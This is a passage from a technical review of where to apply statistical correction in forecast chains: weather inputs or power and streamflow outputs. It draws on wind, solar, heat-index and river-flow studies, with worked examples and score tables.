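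Ensemble copula coupling and the Schaake shuffle restore such links by reordering the values. Modelling all the links statistically at once is rarely practical. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, count 900 million values for five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid with ten levels and 72 forecast times. Smaller problems are feasible, and Muschinski and colleagues model the links between the next day's 24 hourly wind speeds at a single site. Unlike ensemble copula coupling, their method can also correct wrong links between hours.

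Output correction can widen the forecast of the total, but it cannot fully correct the forecast if the correlation changes from day to day. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on half the days and zero on the rest. The true spread of the total is then 11.4 megawatts on the correlated days and 8.5 on the others, but independent draws give 8.5 every day. Because those forecasts have the same spread on both kinds of day, an output correction fitted to them gives a spread of about 10 on both. If the raw members varied together in the right way, their total would have a wider spread on the correlated days, and output correction alone could use that difference. Adding an input correction with independent draws to an output correction can therefore make the final forecast worse.

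### When the order makes no difference

Correcting the input and correcting the output give identical forecasts if the conversion is a straight line and the only fault is in the wind forecast and can be corrected by EMOS. In the earlier wind example, EMOS with *a* = −1, *b* = 1.05, *c* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.25 turned a mean of 9 and a variance of 0.4 into a centre of 8.45 and a variance of 2.0. Suppose power is three times the wind speed, with no conversion error.

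With input correction, tripling the corrected wind gives a power forecast with a centre of 25.35 and a variance of 18, because tripling the wind multiplies its variance by nine. With output correction, the raw power members have a mean of 27 and a variance of 3.6. Applying EMOS with *a* = −3, *b* = 1.05, *c* = 13.5 and *d* = 1.25 gives the same centre, −3 + 1.05 × 27 = 25.35, and the same variance, 13.5 + 1.25 × 3.6 = 18.

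In general, if power is *k* times the wind speed plus a constant *m*, the matching output coefficients are

$$a'=ka+m(1-b),\qquad b'=b,\qquad c'=k^2c,\qquad d'=d$$

Fitting by minimum CRPS finds these coefficients automatically. If every past power observation is a fixed multiple of the wind observation, every CRPS value is multiplied by the same number, so the coefficients that minimize CRPS for wind correspond to those that minimize it for power.

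If the conversion also has a constant error, output correction does better than input correction because *c* can include that error. The advantage is smaller when past data are scarce, because conversion error also makes the power record noisier. In the first example, the power error has a variance of 52, of which the weather accounts for 36, so output correction would need about 44% more past cases to estimate the centre as precisely as input correction does. If the weather record is much longer than the power record, correcting the input could be worth it for that reason alone.

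The equivalence also requires a single input, or several inputs with the same fault. Suppose we add the forecasts for two wind farms, which are 10% too high for farm A and 10% too low for farm B. If each farm produces 30 megawatts, the forecasts are 33 and 27, and their total of 60 is right. If A produces 50 and B 10, the forecasts are 55 and 9, which total 64. If A produces 10 and B 50, the forecasts are 11 and 45, which total 56. Correcting each input separately removes every error, but an output correction uses only the totals, and here three different forecast totals correspond to the same true total of 60.

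### When output correction comes too late

A flat section of the power curve can erase information completely. Suppose a 100-megawatt wind farm reaches full power at a wind speed of 12 metres per second, and below that its output is proportional to the cube of the wind speed. Suppose also that the wind forecasts are 3 metres per second too high.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Raw wind members (m/s) | 13, 13.5, 14 | 14, 14.5, 15 |
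| Power from raw members (MW) | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Wind members without the bias (m/s) | 10, 10.5, 11 | 11, 11.5, 12 |
| Power from corrected members (MW) | 58, 67, 77 | 77, 88, 100 |

The raw wind members differ between the two days, but the raw power members have a mean of 100 and a variance of zero on both, so EMOS has to issue the same forecast for both days when it corrects the output. If such unanimous forecasts of full power have preceded an average output of about 78 megawatts in the past, the corrected forecast would be centred on 78 and wide enough to cover both kinds of day. It could be calibrated, but it would be much less useful than the separate forecasts from the corrected wind.

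*Spatio-temporal estimation of wind speed and wind power using machine learning* (2021) notes that when the estimated wind speed is high and its variance is small, the power estimate stays on the flat part of the power curve with little uncertainty. That low uncertainty is justified only if the wind estimate is unbiased. The flat part is still standard in forecasting models. *UniWind* (2026), a model for day-ahead wind power, learns from data how steeply the curve rises but keeps a plateau at full power.

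The same can happen at the lower end of a conversion. Rain forecasts can be so low that no member produces a flood in the river model. Valdez and colleagues cite this as a reason why correcting river flow forecasts may not make up for heavily biased rain forecasts.

Shutdown in extreme winds causes a different problem. If a farm shuts down at 25 metres per second and the members lie between 24 and 26, some give 100 megawatts and others give zero. Correcting the output with a single-peaked normal distribution would centre the forecast near 50, which the farm is unlikely to produce, and hide the two possibilities that the raw members correctly showed. A method that allows two peaks, such as BMA, would suit this case better.

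These problems are most serious for single turbines and small farms. According to *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (2019), it is highly unlikely that all the turbines in a region are below their starting wind speed, or above their shutdown speed, at the same time. Its data on total German wind power in 2011 show little sign of such limits. A regional total usually still varies with the wind even when some turbines are at full power.

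A forecaster can also prevent the loss by giving the output correction the original wind forecast as an extra input. The correction could then learn to treat unanimous forecasts of full power differently at wind speeds of 13 and 15 metres per second. Neural networks make this easy. Horat and colleagues also tried a network that predicts solar power from the weather forecasts without a separate conversion model.

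### What recalibration can reduce

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a general way to tell which errors a final correction can remove. The result is simplest for a yes-or-no event, such as whether output will exceed 77 megawatts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, as with the CRPS.

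Let *X* be all the information available to the forecaster, such as the full set of wind members, and let *S* be the final stated probability. *Y* is the outcome. Two other probabilities are needed for comparison. *Q* is the true probability of the event given *X*. *C* is how often the event happens when the forecaster states *S*, which is what a perfect recalibration would report. The expected Brier score, with E standing for the average over all cases, is then

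$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{information lost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

The middle term is positive when the forecaster gives the same *S* in situations where the event has different true probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common situations, where the event has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. But the stated probability is always 0.4 away from the true one, which makes the middle term 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the expected score is 0.25.

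Other forecasts of the same event show how the terms behave:

| Stated probability | Miscalibration | Information lost | Irreducible uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the situation | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the situation | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

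Recalibration can turn the first forecast into the second and the third into the fourth, but not the second into the fourth. The second forecast is always 0.5, so recalibrating it gives the same number every time. The third forecast is miscalibrated but still far better than the second.

The wind farm with the flat power curve fits this pattern. If output exceeds 77 megawatts with probability 0.1 on days like the first and 0.9 on days like the second, but the forecasts unanimously predict full power on both, output correction has to assign 0.5 to both. By contrast, output correction can remove the miscalibration caused by the missing conversion error and the uncancelled bias of 6 megawatts. The changing correlation between two farms involves both kinds of loss, so output correction can get the average spread right but cannot restore the difference between days.

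How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information in *X*. In the first example, a forecaster who knows only the wind cannot reduce the conversion error of 4 megawatts, but one who also measures the other variables that affect a turbine might.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove their result for outcomes with a finite number of possible values, but power can take any value in a range. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the CRPS equals the sum of the Brier scores for the events "output is at most *z*" over every threshold *z*. The same three terms therefore apply to a power forecast.

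Measuring them is harder, because finding *C* directly would require many occasions with exactly the same forecast, and two power forecasts are almost never identical. Arnold and colleagues get around this by assuming that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. Their version splits the average CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts distinguish one situation from another, and it is zero for a forecast that never changes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already shown that such a split exists for every strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true distribution optimizes.

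The decomposition describes an ideal correction fitted to unlimited data. With limited data, recalibration may not reduce even the miscalibration term. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested recalibration on German credit records using log loss, which heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Recalibration improved a logistic regression's loss from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63.

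They also warn that recalibrating every stage of a chain does not always help. An early correction can give the same value to situations that were previously distinct, and no later stage can separate them again without access to the original data. Even if the early corrections preserve these distinctions, the final forecast often still needs its own correction.

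## What happened in wind and solar power forecasts

Before 2020, the few studies that recalibrated ensembles for wind power corrected only the weather forecasts. Phipps and colleagues tested whether that was the best stage to correct, in a preprint later published in the journal *Wind Energy*.

### Two German wind parks and two Swedish price zones

Open power records for single wind parks are hard to find, so Phipps and colleagues simulated two German parks, one onshore with a capacity of 130 megawatts and one offshore with 400. For Sweden they used actual wind generation from price zones 3 and 4, which contain most of the country's wind power. Generation averaged 671 megawatts in zone 3 and 448 in zone 4. The test forecasts extended up to 24 hours ahead and covered January to August 2018 for the parks and January 2018 to August 2019 for the zones.

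The two main conversion models were a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Both predicted power from the weather, the power 24 hours earlier and the calendar. The researchers fitted both models to reconstructed past weather.

The first row of this table is typical of zone 3, and the other rows are exceptions to the general pattern. All figures are average CRPS in megawatts.

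| Place and conversion model | Hours ahead | No correction | Input only | Output only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 3, random forest | 3 | 60.71 | 69.96 | 46.08 | 45.20 |
| Onshore park, random forest | 12 | 5.34 | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Onshore park, random forest | 18 | 5.68 | 5.78 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| Zone 4, neural network | 6 | 48.68 | 68.62 | 44.24 | 50.78 |

In zone 3, output correction lowered the CRPS at every lead time for both main models. Phipps and colleagues report a reduction of 20 to 40%, but the reduction calculated from their published average scores is 15 to 35%. Input correction alone made the forecasts worse in all 16 combinations of model and lead time, usually by about 10%.

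Input correction did less harm elsewhere. It improved the forecasts in 9 of 16 combinations in zone 4 and in 13 of 16 at the German parks. At the parks, its gain was usually below 4%, while output correction typically gained 5 to 15%. Input correction probably compares better with output correction at these parks than it would at real ones, because they are simulated. The simulator calculates power from reconstructed weather and doesn't include broken turbines or maintenance days, which leaves less conversion error for output correction to fix.

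Input correction did better than output correction in only 4 of the 48 combinations, all of them at the German parks. One was the random forest's 12-hour forecast for the onshore park, where both corrections together did best. With a gamma distribution instead of the truncated normal, output correction did better than input correction in that case, scoring 4.21 against 4.44. At 18 hours, every correction in the table made the random forest's forecast slightly worse. The German test covered only eight months, so differences this small could be due to chance.

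Small gains from output correction may also reflect how the forecasts were scored. An output-corrected forecast is a smooth distribution, while the raw and input-corrected forecasts are sets of 51 values. Even if the 51 values come from a perfectly calibrated distribution, their expected CRPS is 1/51, or about 2%, higher than that of the distribution itself. This effect alone could account for the 1.3% improvement that output correction made to the random forest's 21-hour forecast in zone 4, but not for the gains in zone 3.

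Once Phipps and colleagues had corrected the output, correcting the input as well made little difference. It lowered the CRPS in 26 of the 48 combinations, raised it in 20 and left it unchanged in two. They recommend correcting only the output, since that takes one fit for power instead of five fits for power and the four weather variables.

### Testing the explanation

Phipps and colleagues suspect that input correction gave weak results because the power model makes its own errors and because a model fitted to real weather is not designed to pass on the uncertainty in an ensemble. They did not test this with a separate experiment, but some of their results are relevant to it.

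In their 12-hour-ahead forecasts for the onshore park, EMOS made the wind and temperature histograms almost flat. The power forecasts made from the corrected weather were still almost as underdispersed as before, and only output correction made their histogram flat. This suggests that the power forecasts left out the power model's own error in converting weather to power.

*Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (Dantas and Browell, 2025) measured both kinds of uncertainty at 73 British wind farms. Conversion uncertainty mattered more at short lead times and weather uncertainty at longer ones. The change usually came at shorter lead times for offshore farms. The Phipps forecasts extended only 24 hours ahead, so there may have been relatively little weather uncertainty to correct. Input correction might do better several days ahead.

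Dantas and Browell also put the missing uncertainty back into the chain. Their conversion model turns each ensemble member into a range of possible power values instead of just one. They then combine these ranges into one forecast using four coefficients fitted to past power. The method therefore still corrects the forecast at the end. They report state-of-the-art results for lead times from 6 to 162 hours.

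However, something other than the omitted error in converting weather to power must explain why input correction made the zone 3 forecasts worse. If that omission were the only remaining fault, a better weather forecast would still give a better power forecast, though not a fully calibrated one. The correction may have broken links between the weather variables, for example, or exposed errors that had previously cancelled out.

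Lost links between weather variables are a plausible cause in some cases. Phipps and colleagues gave their models the wind speed and its west–east and south–north components, and drew all three independently. The components determine the speed, so components of 3 and 4 metres per second mean a speed of 5, but independent draws could pair them with a speed of 12. Such combinations never occur in a neural network's training data, so the network may respond to them erratically.

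This may have happened in zone 4 when the researchers used a small neural network as the conversion model. Input correction raised its CRPS at every lead time, by as much as 57% at 9 hours. Using both corrections was worse than correcting the output alone at six of the eight lead times, and worse than using neither in the 6-hour forecast shown in the table. However, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that restoring the links made no noticeable difference, which is evidence against this explanation.

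Lost links between weather inputs cannot be the main cause in zone 3. Phipps and colleagues also tried a simpler regression that used only wind speed and the hour of the day. With one weather input, it had no such links to lose, but input correction still raised the CRPS in zone 3 by 6 to 19%.

A better explanation is that two errors cancelled. The Swedish record contains raw megawatts, which rise when operators build new turbines. If capacity grew after 2017, a conversion model fitted to 2015–2017 would predict too little power in 2018 and 2019. Wind forecasts that were too high, as they were at the onshore German park, would partly offset this shortfall, and correcting them would remove the offset. Growing capacity would also help to explain why output correction improved forecasts so much more in zone 3 than at the simulated parks, where capacity was constant, because the correction's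 40-day rolling window could follow the growth. Confirming this would require comparing the average bias of the power forecasts before and after input correction.

### A solar plant in California

Horat and colleagues applied the same four strategies to a 20-megawatt solar plant in southern California. Their conversion model uses a series of physical formulas to calculate the sun's position, split the sunlight into direct and diffuse parts, and work out how much power the panels produce at the forecast temperature and wind speed. For input correction, they recalibrated only the sunlight forecasts. They fitted the corrections to data from July 2017 to the end of 2019 and tested them on data from 2020.

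The comparison covered EMOS and neural networks, each fitted either once for the whole day or separately for every hour. Of the two whole-day models, only the network received the hour as an input. The table gives the average CRPS. Without correction, it was 14.68 watts per square metre for sunlight and 0.689 megawatts for power.

| Correction method | Corrected sunlight | Power, input only | Power, output only | Power, both |
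|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS, whole day | 11.51 | 0.676 | 0.564 | 0.573 |
| EMOS, hourly | 11.08 | 0.651 | 0.305 | 0.306 |
| Neural network, whole day | 11.26 | 0.639 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Neural network, hourly | 11.05 | 0.644 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The best correction improved the sunlight forecasts by 25%, but input correction never improved the power forecasts by more than about 7%. Output correction improved them by up to 57%, and adding input correction to it gained almost nothing. (Elsewhere in the paper the raw power score appears as 0.698, but the percentages that Horat and colleagues report match 0.689.)

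The form of the correction mattered as much as where it was applied. Output correction improved the forecasts by 56% with a separate EMOS fit for each hour, but by only 18% with a single fit for the whole day. The raw power forecasts were too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon, and a single fit cannot correct both errors.

This daily pattern seems to come from the conversion. The raw sunlight forecasts were too low throughout the day, so they cannot explain power forecasts that were too high in the morning. A small timing error or a wrong assumption about the direction the panels face would produce such a pattern. Correcting the sunlight forecasts could not remove either error.

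The 57% gain may therefore reflect this conversion model more than solar power in general. The plant's power record was itself simulated, using different software from the conversion model, so the output correction may partly have corrected for systematic differences between two sets of formulas. A real plant also has dirty panels and faults, which are harder to predict.

### Forecasting solar power without a chain

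Horat and colleagues also trained a network to predict power from the weather forecasts without a conversion model. It scored 0.298, compared with 0.294 for the best chain, and its calibration was similar to the corrected chain's. In daylight hours, intervals meant to contain 96.1% of observations contained 96.7% for this network, 96.0% for the corrected chain and only 44.7% for the raw chain.

The direct network needs past weather forecasts paired with past power output, as output correction does, but it needs no information about the plant's design. An uncorrected physical chain needs no power history, so an operator can use one for a plant that has just opened. With enough data, the physical formulas added very little accuracy at this site.

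Training a separate network for each hour worked less well, both with the chain and without it. Around 1 and 2 p.m., the prediction intervals were up to 18 megawatts wide for a plant that produces at most 20. Horat and colleagues attribute this to the heavily skewed output observed at those hours, which a censored normal distribution probably fits badly.

They also expected that conversion models built for physics-based weather forecasts might work less well with AI weather models, which probably make different systematic errors. In *Post-Processing of ML-Based Weather Prediction for Solar Capacity Factor Forecasting*, Kraayvanger and Quinting (2026) use machine learning to turn AI weather forecasts into forecasts of solar output as a share of capacity. They conclude that this step is essential for reliable forecasts, and plan to compare several weather models.

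### Tests on measured power

Studies of real solar plants in Hungary have since reached the same conclusion about where to correct. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Optimal place to apply post-processing in the deterministic photovoltaic power forecasting workflow*, compared the four strategies at three plants, using data from 2017 to 2020 and forecasts that were single values rather than distributions. Once they had corrected the power forecasts, also correcting the sunlight forecasts helped only marginally, if at all. They tested both ground measurements and satellite estimates as the true sunlight.

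Mayer, Yang and Markovics (2025), in *The complexity and dimensionality of making deterministic photovoltaic power forecasts*, extended the comparison to five plants and 16 ways of turning an ensemble into a single power forecast. Using an ensemble instead of one weather forecast reduced the error by 5%. The only step they found indispensable was correcting the bias of the final power forecast.

Neither study shows what happens to the spread of a probability forecast. In *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025) used full probability forecasts for seven Hungarian plants but corrected only the output. They fitted seven correction methods to data from 2019–2022 and tested them on day-ahead forecasts for 2023. EMOS, fitted separately for each quarter of an hour, lowered the average CRPS by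 11%, and the best neural network lowered it by 15%.

These gains are much smaller than the 57% in California. One likely reason is that the Hungarian conversion model was more detailed, covering shading between rows of panels and losses in cables and inverters. Real plants also have less predictable errors, although Mayer and colleagues removed the most obvious ones by excluding daytime records with zero output, which they took as signs of faults or maintenance.

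They also split the CRPS into components, expressed as percentages of average daytime output. The best network reduced miscalibration from 7.6% to 0.4%, but calibrating the forecasts also made them less sharp. The component that measures how well forecasts distinguish one situation from another fell from 36.1% to 32.1%, so the total score improved by only about 3 percentage points.

*Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) describes ensemble forecasts of Danish wind power whose members cluster too closely around their median. Correcting the power forecasts made them almost perfectly reliable. Like the seven-plant study, this supports correcting the output but doesn't compare it with correcting the input.

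A fairly small group of researchers produced this evidence. Sebastian Lerch is an author of the Phipps, Horat and seven-plant studies, and Martin János Mayer and Dazhi Yang worked on all three Hungarian ones. The measured solar plants are also all in one country. Even so, the studies found that input correction adds little after output correction for both wind and solar power, in simulated and measured data, and with physical and statistical conversion models.

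### When the conversion has no error

If conversion error is the main reason for correcting the output, the order should matter much less when the conversion is exact. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts*, studied such a case. Heat indices combine temperature and humidity into one number that indicates how much heat affects people. One of their two indices, the discomfort index, is

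$$T-0.0055\,(100-H)(T-14.5)$$

where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius and *H* the relative humidity in percent. At 30 degrees the index is 25.7 with 50% humidity and 28.3 with 80%. Most people feel discomfort above 27.

The researchers used the same formula to calculate the observed index from the temperature and humidity measured at each station, so correct inputs give a correct index, with no conversion error.

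The study compared three corrections of ECMWF forecasts for 1,459 European weather stations in the summer of 2017. The first corrected temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity) jointly, using an extended version of EMOS that also models the link between them. The second corrected each separately and restored the link with ensemble copula coupling. The third calculated the index from the uncorrected ensemble members and then corrected the index.

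Correcting the inputs jointly gave the best average CRPS, correcting the output came a close second, and correcting the inputs separately came last. Up to seven days ahead, the CRPS of the competing EMOS forecasts differed significantly at fewer than 6% of stations. All three methods clearly improved on the raw ensemble for about the first six days.

Output correction clearly beat both input corrections for dangerous heat, when Baran and colleagues scored only the part of the forecast above a discomfort index of 27. They had designed output correction for the index itself and chosen its distribution partly because it fitted the extremes. They therefore recommend correcting the index directly in most cases. However, corrected temperature and dew point forecasts can be reused for any index based on those two variables, including one that has no correction of its own.

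## River flow forecasts and the cases where correcting inputs helps

A river carries rain that fell days earlier and snow that fell months earlier, while a turbine's power depends on the wind at that moment. A river flow forecast can be wrong even when the weather forecast is perfect, because the model may start with too much or too little water in the ground. Hydrologists call input correction preprocessing and output correction postprocessing. Their comparisons of the two have given more varied results than similar comparisons for wind and solar power, and input correction sometimes did better.

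### The water already in the catchment

A catchment is the land that drains to a given point on a river. A river model tracks the water stored in the catchment's snow, soil and groundwater, adds the forecast rain, and calculates how much water reaches the river each day. The amounts stored when the forecast begins are the model's initial state. Forecasters cannot measure these amounts across a whole catchment, so they usually estimate them by running the model on past weather.

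A simplified catchment with a single store shows how long an error in the initial state lasts. Each day the rain enters the store, which then releases a fraction *k* of its water into the river. If the initial amount is wrong by $e$ and the rain forecast for day *s* is wrong by $p_s$, the flow forecast for day *t* is wrong by

$$k\left[(1-k)^{t-1}\,e+\sum_{s=1}^{t}(1-k)^{t-s}\,p_s\right]$$

The effect of the initial error shrinks as the water drains away, while each day adds a new rain error. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 millimetres for the initial error and 3 millimetres for each day's rain error, and all the errors are unrelated. The table shows the share of the variance in the flow error that comes from the initial error.

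| Days ahead | Fast catchment (releases 30% a day) | Slow catchment (releases 5% a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 36% | 55% |
| 7 | 3% | 29% |

Real rain forecasts also get worse with lead time, so weather errors become dominant sooner than in this example.

Hydrologists separate weather errors from river model errors by scoring a forecast against both measured flow and simulated flow, which the river model calculates from the observed weather. The simulated flow contains the river model's errors, so comparing a forecast with it measures only the weather forecast's errors. Sharma, Siddique and colleagues (2018), in *Relative effects of statistical preprocessing and postprocessing*, scored forecasts both ways at four gauges in the Susquehanna basin in the eastern United States. At one gauge, forecasts of high flow one day ahead had a Brier skill score (where 1 is perfect) of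 0.79 against simulated flow but only 0.38 against measured flow, even after output correction. Seven days ahead, the two scores were nearly the same at all four gauges because weather errors dominated by then.

The balance also depends on how much water is in the river. Benninga, Booij and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of ensemble streamflow forecasts under varied hydrometeorological conditions*, found that weather forecast errors mattered more for high flows and river model errors for low flows. In dry periods most of the flow comes from stored water, so the rain forecast has little effect on the streamflow forecast.

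### Four forecasting systems in Quebec

Valdez and colleagues tested how correcting rain forecasts affects flow forecasts in 30 catchments in Quebec, using ECMWF forecasts from 2011 to 2016. They built four forecasting systems, each using 50 rain members. System A ran the members through one river model. System B added an ensemble Kalman filter, which adjusts the model's stored water to fit the latest measured flow and produces 50 versions of the initial state. System C used seven river models without the filter, and system D combined the filter with the seven models.

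The rain correction was a version of EMOS with a censored, shifted gamma distribution, followed by ensemble copula coupling. It reduced the average overestimate in one-day-ahead rain forecasts from 13% to 2%. The table shows how much it then improved the flow forecasts. Reliability here is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals, and a positive figure means the gap shrank.

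| System | Uncertainties represented | Members | CRPS, day 1 | CRPS, day 6 | Reliability, day 1 | Reliability, day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rain | 50 | +13.9% | +6.1% | +4.8% | +20.8% |
| B | Rain, initial state | 2,500 | +18.8% | +10.1% | +19.7% | +55.2% |
| C | Rain, river model | 350 | +2.1% | +5.9% | +0.3% | +9.2% |
| D | All three | 17,500 | +1.2% | +3.5% | −6.4% | +9.5% |

System A's forecasts for the first day were far too narrow. Valdez and colleagues checked nine intervals with stated coverage from 10% to 90%, and the actual coverage differed from it by 47 percentage points on average. The stated levels average 50%, so if all the intervals were too narrow, they contained only about 3% of the observations on average. All 50 members started with the same water in the ground, and one day of different rainfall had barely changed the flow. Correcting the rainfall inputs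 reduced the average difference only to about 45 points.

The Kalman filter improved the forecasts more than the rain correction did. With the rain uncorrected, the day-1 CRPS was 0.12 in system A and 0.08 in system B, a third lower. The filter corrects the model's state, which lies between the input and the output of the chain. The wind power models in the earlier studies had no such state to correct.

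System D shows that correcting the inputs can make a chain less reliable when it already has enough spread. The filter indirectly accounts for some of the river model's errors, and the seven models account for them again, so system D was already overdispersed on day 1. The corrected rain forecasts widened it further. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 6.4% fall to system B, but the listed figures and the explanation both point to D.)

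By day 6, the corrected rain forecasts were slightly less reliable than the raw ones, yet the flow forecasts became more reliable in all four systems. Valdez and colleagues explain that the correction made the rain ensemble wide enough to compensate for spread missing elsewhere in the chain, so two errors in spread partly cancelled.

The rain correction helped most in catchments smaller than 3,000 square kilometres and had almost no effect in larger ones. A storm forecast in slightly the wrong place may miss a small catchment but still fall within a large one. Valdez and colleagues did not test correcting the flow forecasts, so their results do not show which correction is better. But they argue that correcting the rain is not worth the effort if a later correction of the flow will deal with all sources of error together.

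### Norway, where input correction did better

The main evidence against correcting only the output comes from 119 catchments in Norway. Hegdahl, Engeland and colleagues (2023), in *Pre- and postprocessing flood forecasts using Bayesian model averaging*, used two years of ECMWF forecasts up to nine days ahead to test all eight combinations of correcting or not correcting temperature, rain and flow. Across all flows, correcting the output improved the flow forecasts only up to two or three days ahead. Beyond three days, correcting temperature and rain improved them in 50 to 90% of the catchments.

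In the 2021 preprint of the study, *The benefits of pre- and postprocessing streamflow forecasts*, combining output correction with temperature correction gave the best CRPS up to three days ahead. At longer lead times, correcting only the temperature, or the temperature and the rain, did best. Correcting only the output seemed least effective, especially for floods.

Hegdahl and colleagues attribute this partly to snow, which melts only above a threshold temperature. Suppose the temperature forecasts are 2 degrees too low, and the ensemble members are −2, −1.5 and −1 degrees on one day and −5, −4.5 and −4 on another. The river model calculates no melt on either day, but it would calculate some on the first if the bias were removed. Correcting the output cannot recover this difference between the days, as with unanimous forecasts of full power.

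The short training period may also have disadvantaged output correction. The researchers fitted each correction separately for every catchment and lead time, using at most 45 pairs of forecast and outcome from the 45 days before the forecast. A river reaches its mean annual flood only about once every 2.3 years, so most of these windows contained no flood of that size. In their *Authors reply to Referee#2* (2021), the researchers acknowledge that errors in extreme events may differ greatly from those in the training window, and suggest training on similar past events instead.

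An even more important limitation is that the preprint checked the forecasts against simulated flow. Hegdahl and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the weather forecasts, but it removed the errors that output correction is best placed to fix. When tested against measured flow from 1980 to 1995, their river model left an average of 27% of the variance unexplained, and none of that error counted in the comparison.

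The aim of isolating weather errors implies that the forecasts and the simulated flow started from the same stored water. If so, errors in the initial state cannot explain why output correction was useful in the first three days. Hegdahl and colleagues instead point out that global weather ensembles often have too little spread at short lead times. Output correction can add that spread directly. As the raw ensemble widens, there is less to correct, and at nine days output correction gave less reliable forecasts than input correction in the catchment that the preprint presents as typical.

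### Floods on the coast and inland

The best place to correct flood forecasts depended on what caused the floods. In catchments on the Norwegian coast, where heavy rain causes most floods, correcting the inputs helped more than correcting the outputs. Rain correction worked best on the western and southern coasts for forecasts one and five days ahead. Output correction was more useful in high inland catchments, where floods develop more slowly as snow melts.

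The two corrections worked against each other in forecasts of a flood on the west coast in October 2014. The raw forecasts were too low. Correcting the rain raised some ensemble members enough to reach the simulated flood, but correcting the flow afterwards lowered them again. But some of the corrected rain amounts were physically implausible, so the high members were not necessarily good forecasts.

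These flood comparisons have another weakness, because the CRPS covered only days when a flood occurred. A method that often predicts floods that don't happen can still score well, since its false alarms are left out. Hegdahl and colleagues therefore also used the critical success index, which divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed floods. They counted a forecast as a warning when at least 10 of the 51 ensemble members exceeded the mean annual flood.

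By this measure output correction did better. For spring floods two to five days ahead, schemes that included output correction scored best in more catchments than input correction alone, and beyond five days the two were about equal. For autumn floods, output correction greatly improved warnings one day ahead. More than three days ahead, the forecasts had some ability to predict autumn floods in only 6 of 40 catchments, and in those six the successful schemes corrected the temperature.

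### Tests with longer records

Sharma and colleagues had much more past data for their Susquehanna forecasts. They used American reforecasts for 2004 to 2012, fitted each correction to seven years and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had tested all nine. They corrected the rain forecasts, the flow forecasts, or both, and compared the resulting flow forecasts, made up to seven days ahead, with measured flow.

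Using both corrections gave the best forecasts most consistently. Output correction alone was often nearly as good and was slightly more effective than input correction alone, although the differences were usually within the margin of error. Input correction helped little in the first three days and more at longer lead times. This agrees with the Norwegian result on when input correction is useful, but in the Susquehanna basin output correction also remained useful.

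Output correction had a clear advantage at one gauge. An upstream reservoir, which the river model did not include, probably raised low flows there in the colder half of the year. The raw one-day-ahead forecasts had a CRPS skill of about 0.1 at this gauge, compared with 0.4 at the smallest basin. Correcting the rain could not make up for the missing reservoir, but correcting the flow raised the skill to the smallest basin's level.

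Sharma and colleagues also split the CRPS into a reliability part and the score that would remain if the forecasts were perfectly reliable. Output correction mainly improved the reliability part. Input correction improved both, and in many cases it gave the lowest remaining score of the four strategies. One would expect this if output correction removes miscalibration while input correction also preserves useful differences between forecasts.

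Earlier results from a simpler river model are similar. In *Post-processing of medium-range probabilistic hydrological forecasting*, Roulin and Vannitsem (2015) made flow forecasts from ECMWF reforecasts and found that correcting the flow forecasts improved the scores more than correcting the rain forecasts did. Correcting the rain forecasts as well helped further when they had large biases. Correcting the flow forecasts also removed most of the effect of badly chosen model parameters. In winter, errors in the initial state affected the scores more than errors in the model's structure.

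### A Polish river where neither correction worked

Benninga and colleagues tested both corrections on the Biała Tarnowska, a mountain river in southern Poland. They used quantile mapping, which replaces a forecast with the past observation of the same rank. For example, if 10% of past forecasts exceeded 12 cubic metres per second and 10% of observations exceeded 15, the correction changes a forecast of 12 to 15.

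They took care not to correct the weather errors twice. When they corrected both the input and the output, they fitted the output correction to the difference between simulated and measured flow, so that it corrected only the river model's errors. When they corrected only the output, they fitted the correction to the raw flow forecasts, so that it corrected weather and river model errors together.

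Even so, the chain with no correction had the best CRPS. Correcting the temperature and rain forecasts improved them slightly, but this did not improve the river flow forecasts. The corrections improved scores in the two years used to fit them, November 2011 to October 2013, but failed on the four preceding years because the bias varied greatly from year to year. Changes to ECMWF's model may have contributed. Benninga and colleagues recommend fitting corrections to ECMWF's reforecasts, which cover 20 years.

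### Neural networks that learn the correction

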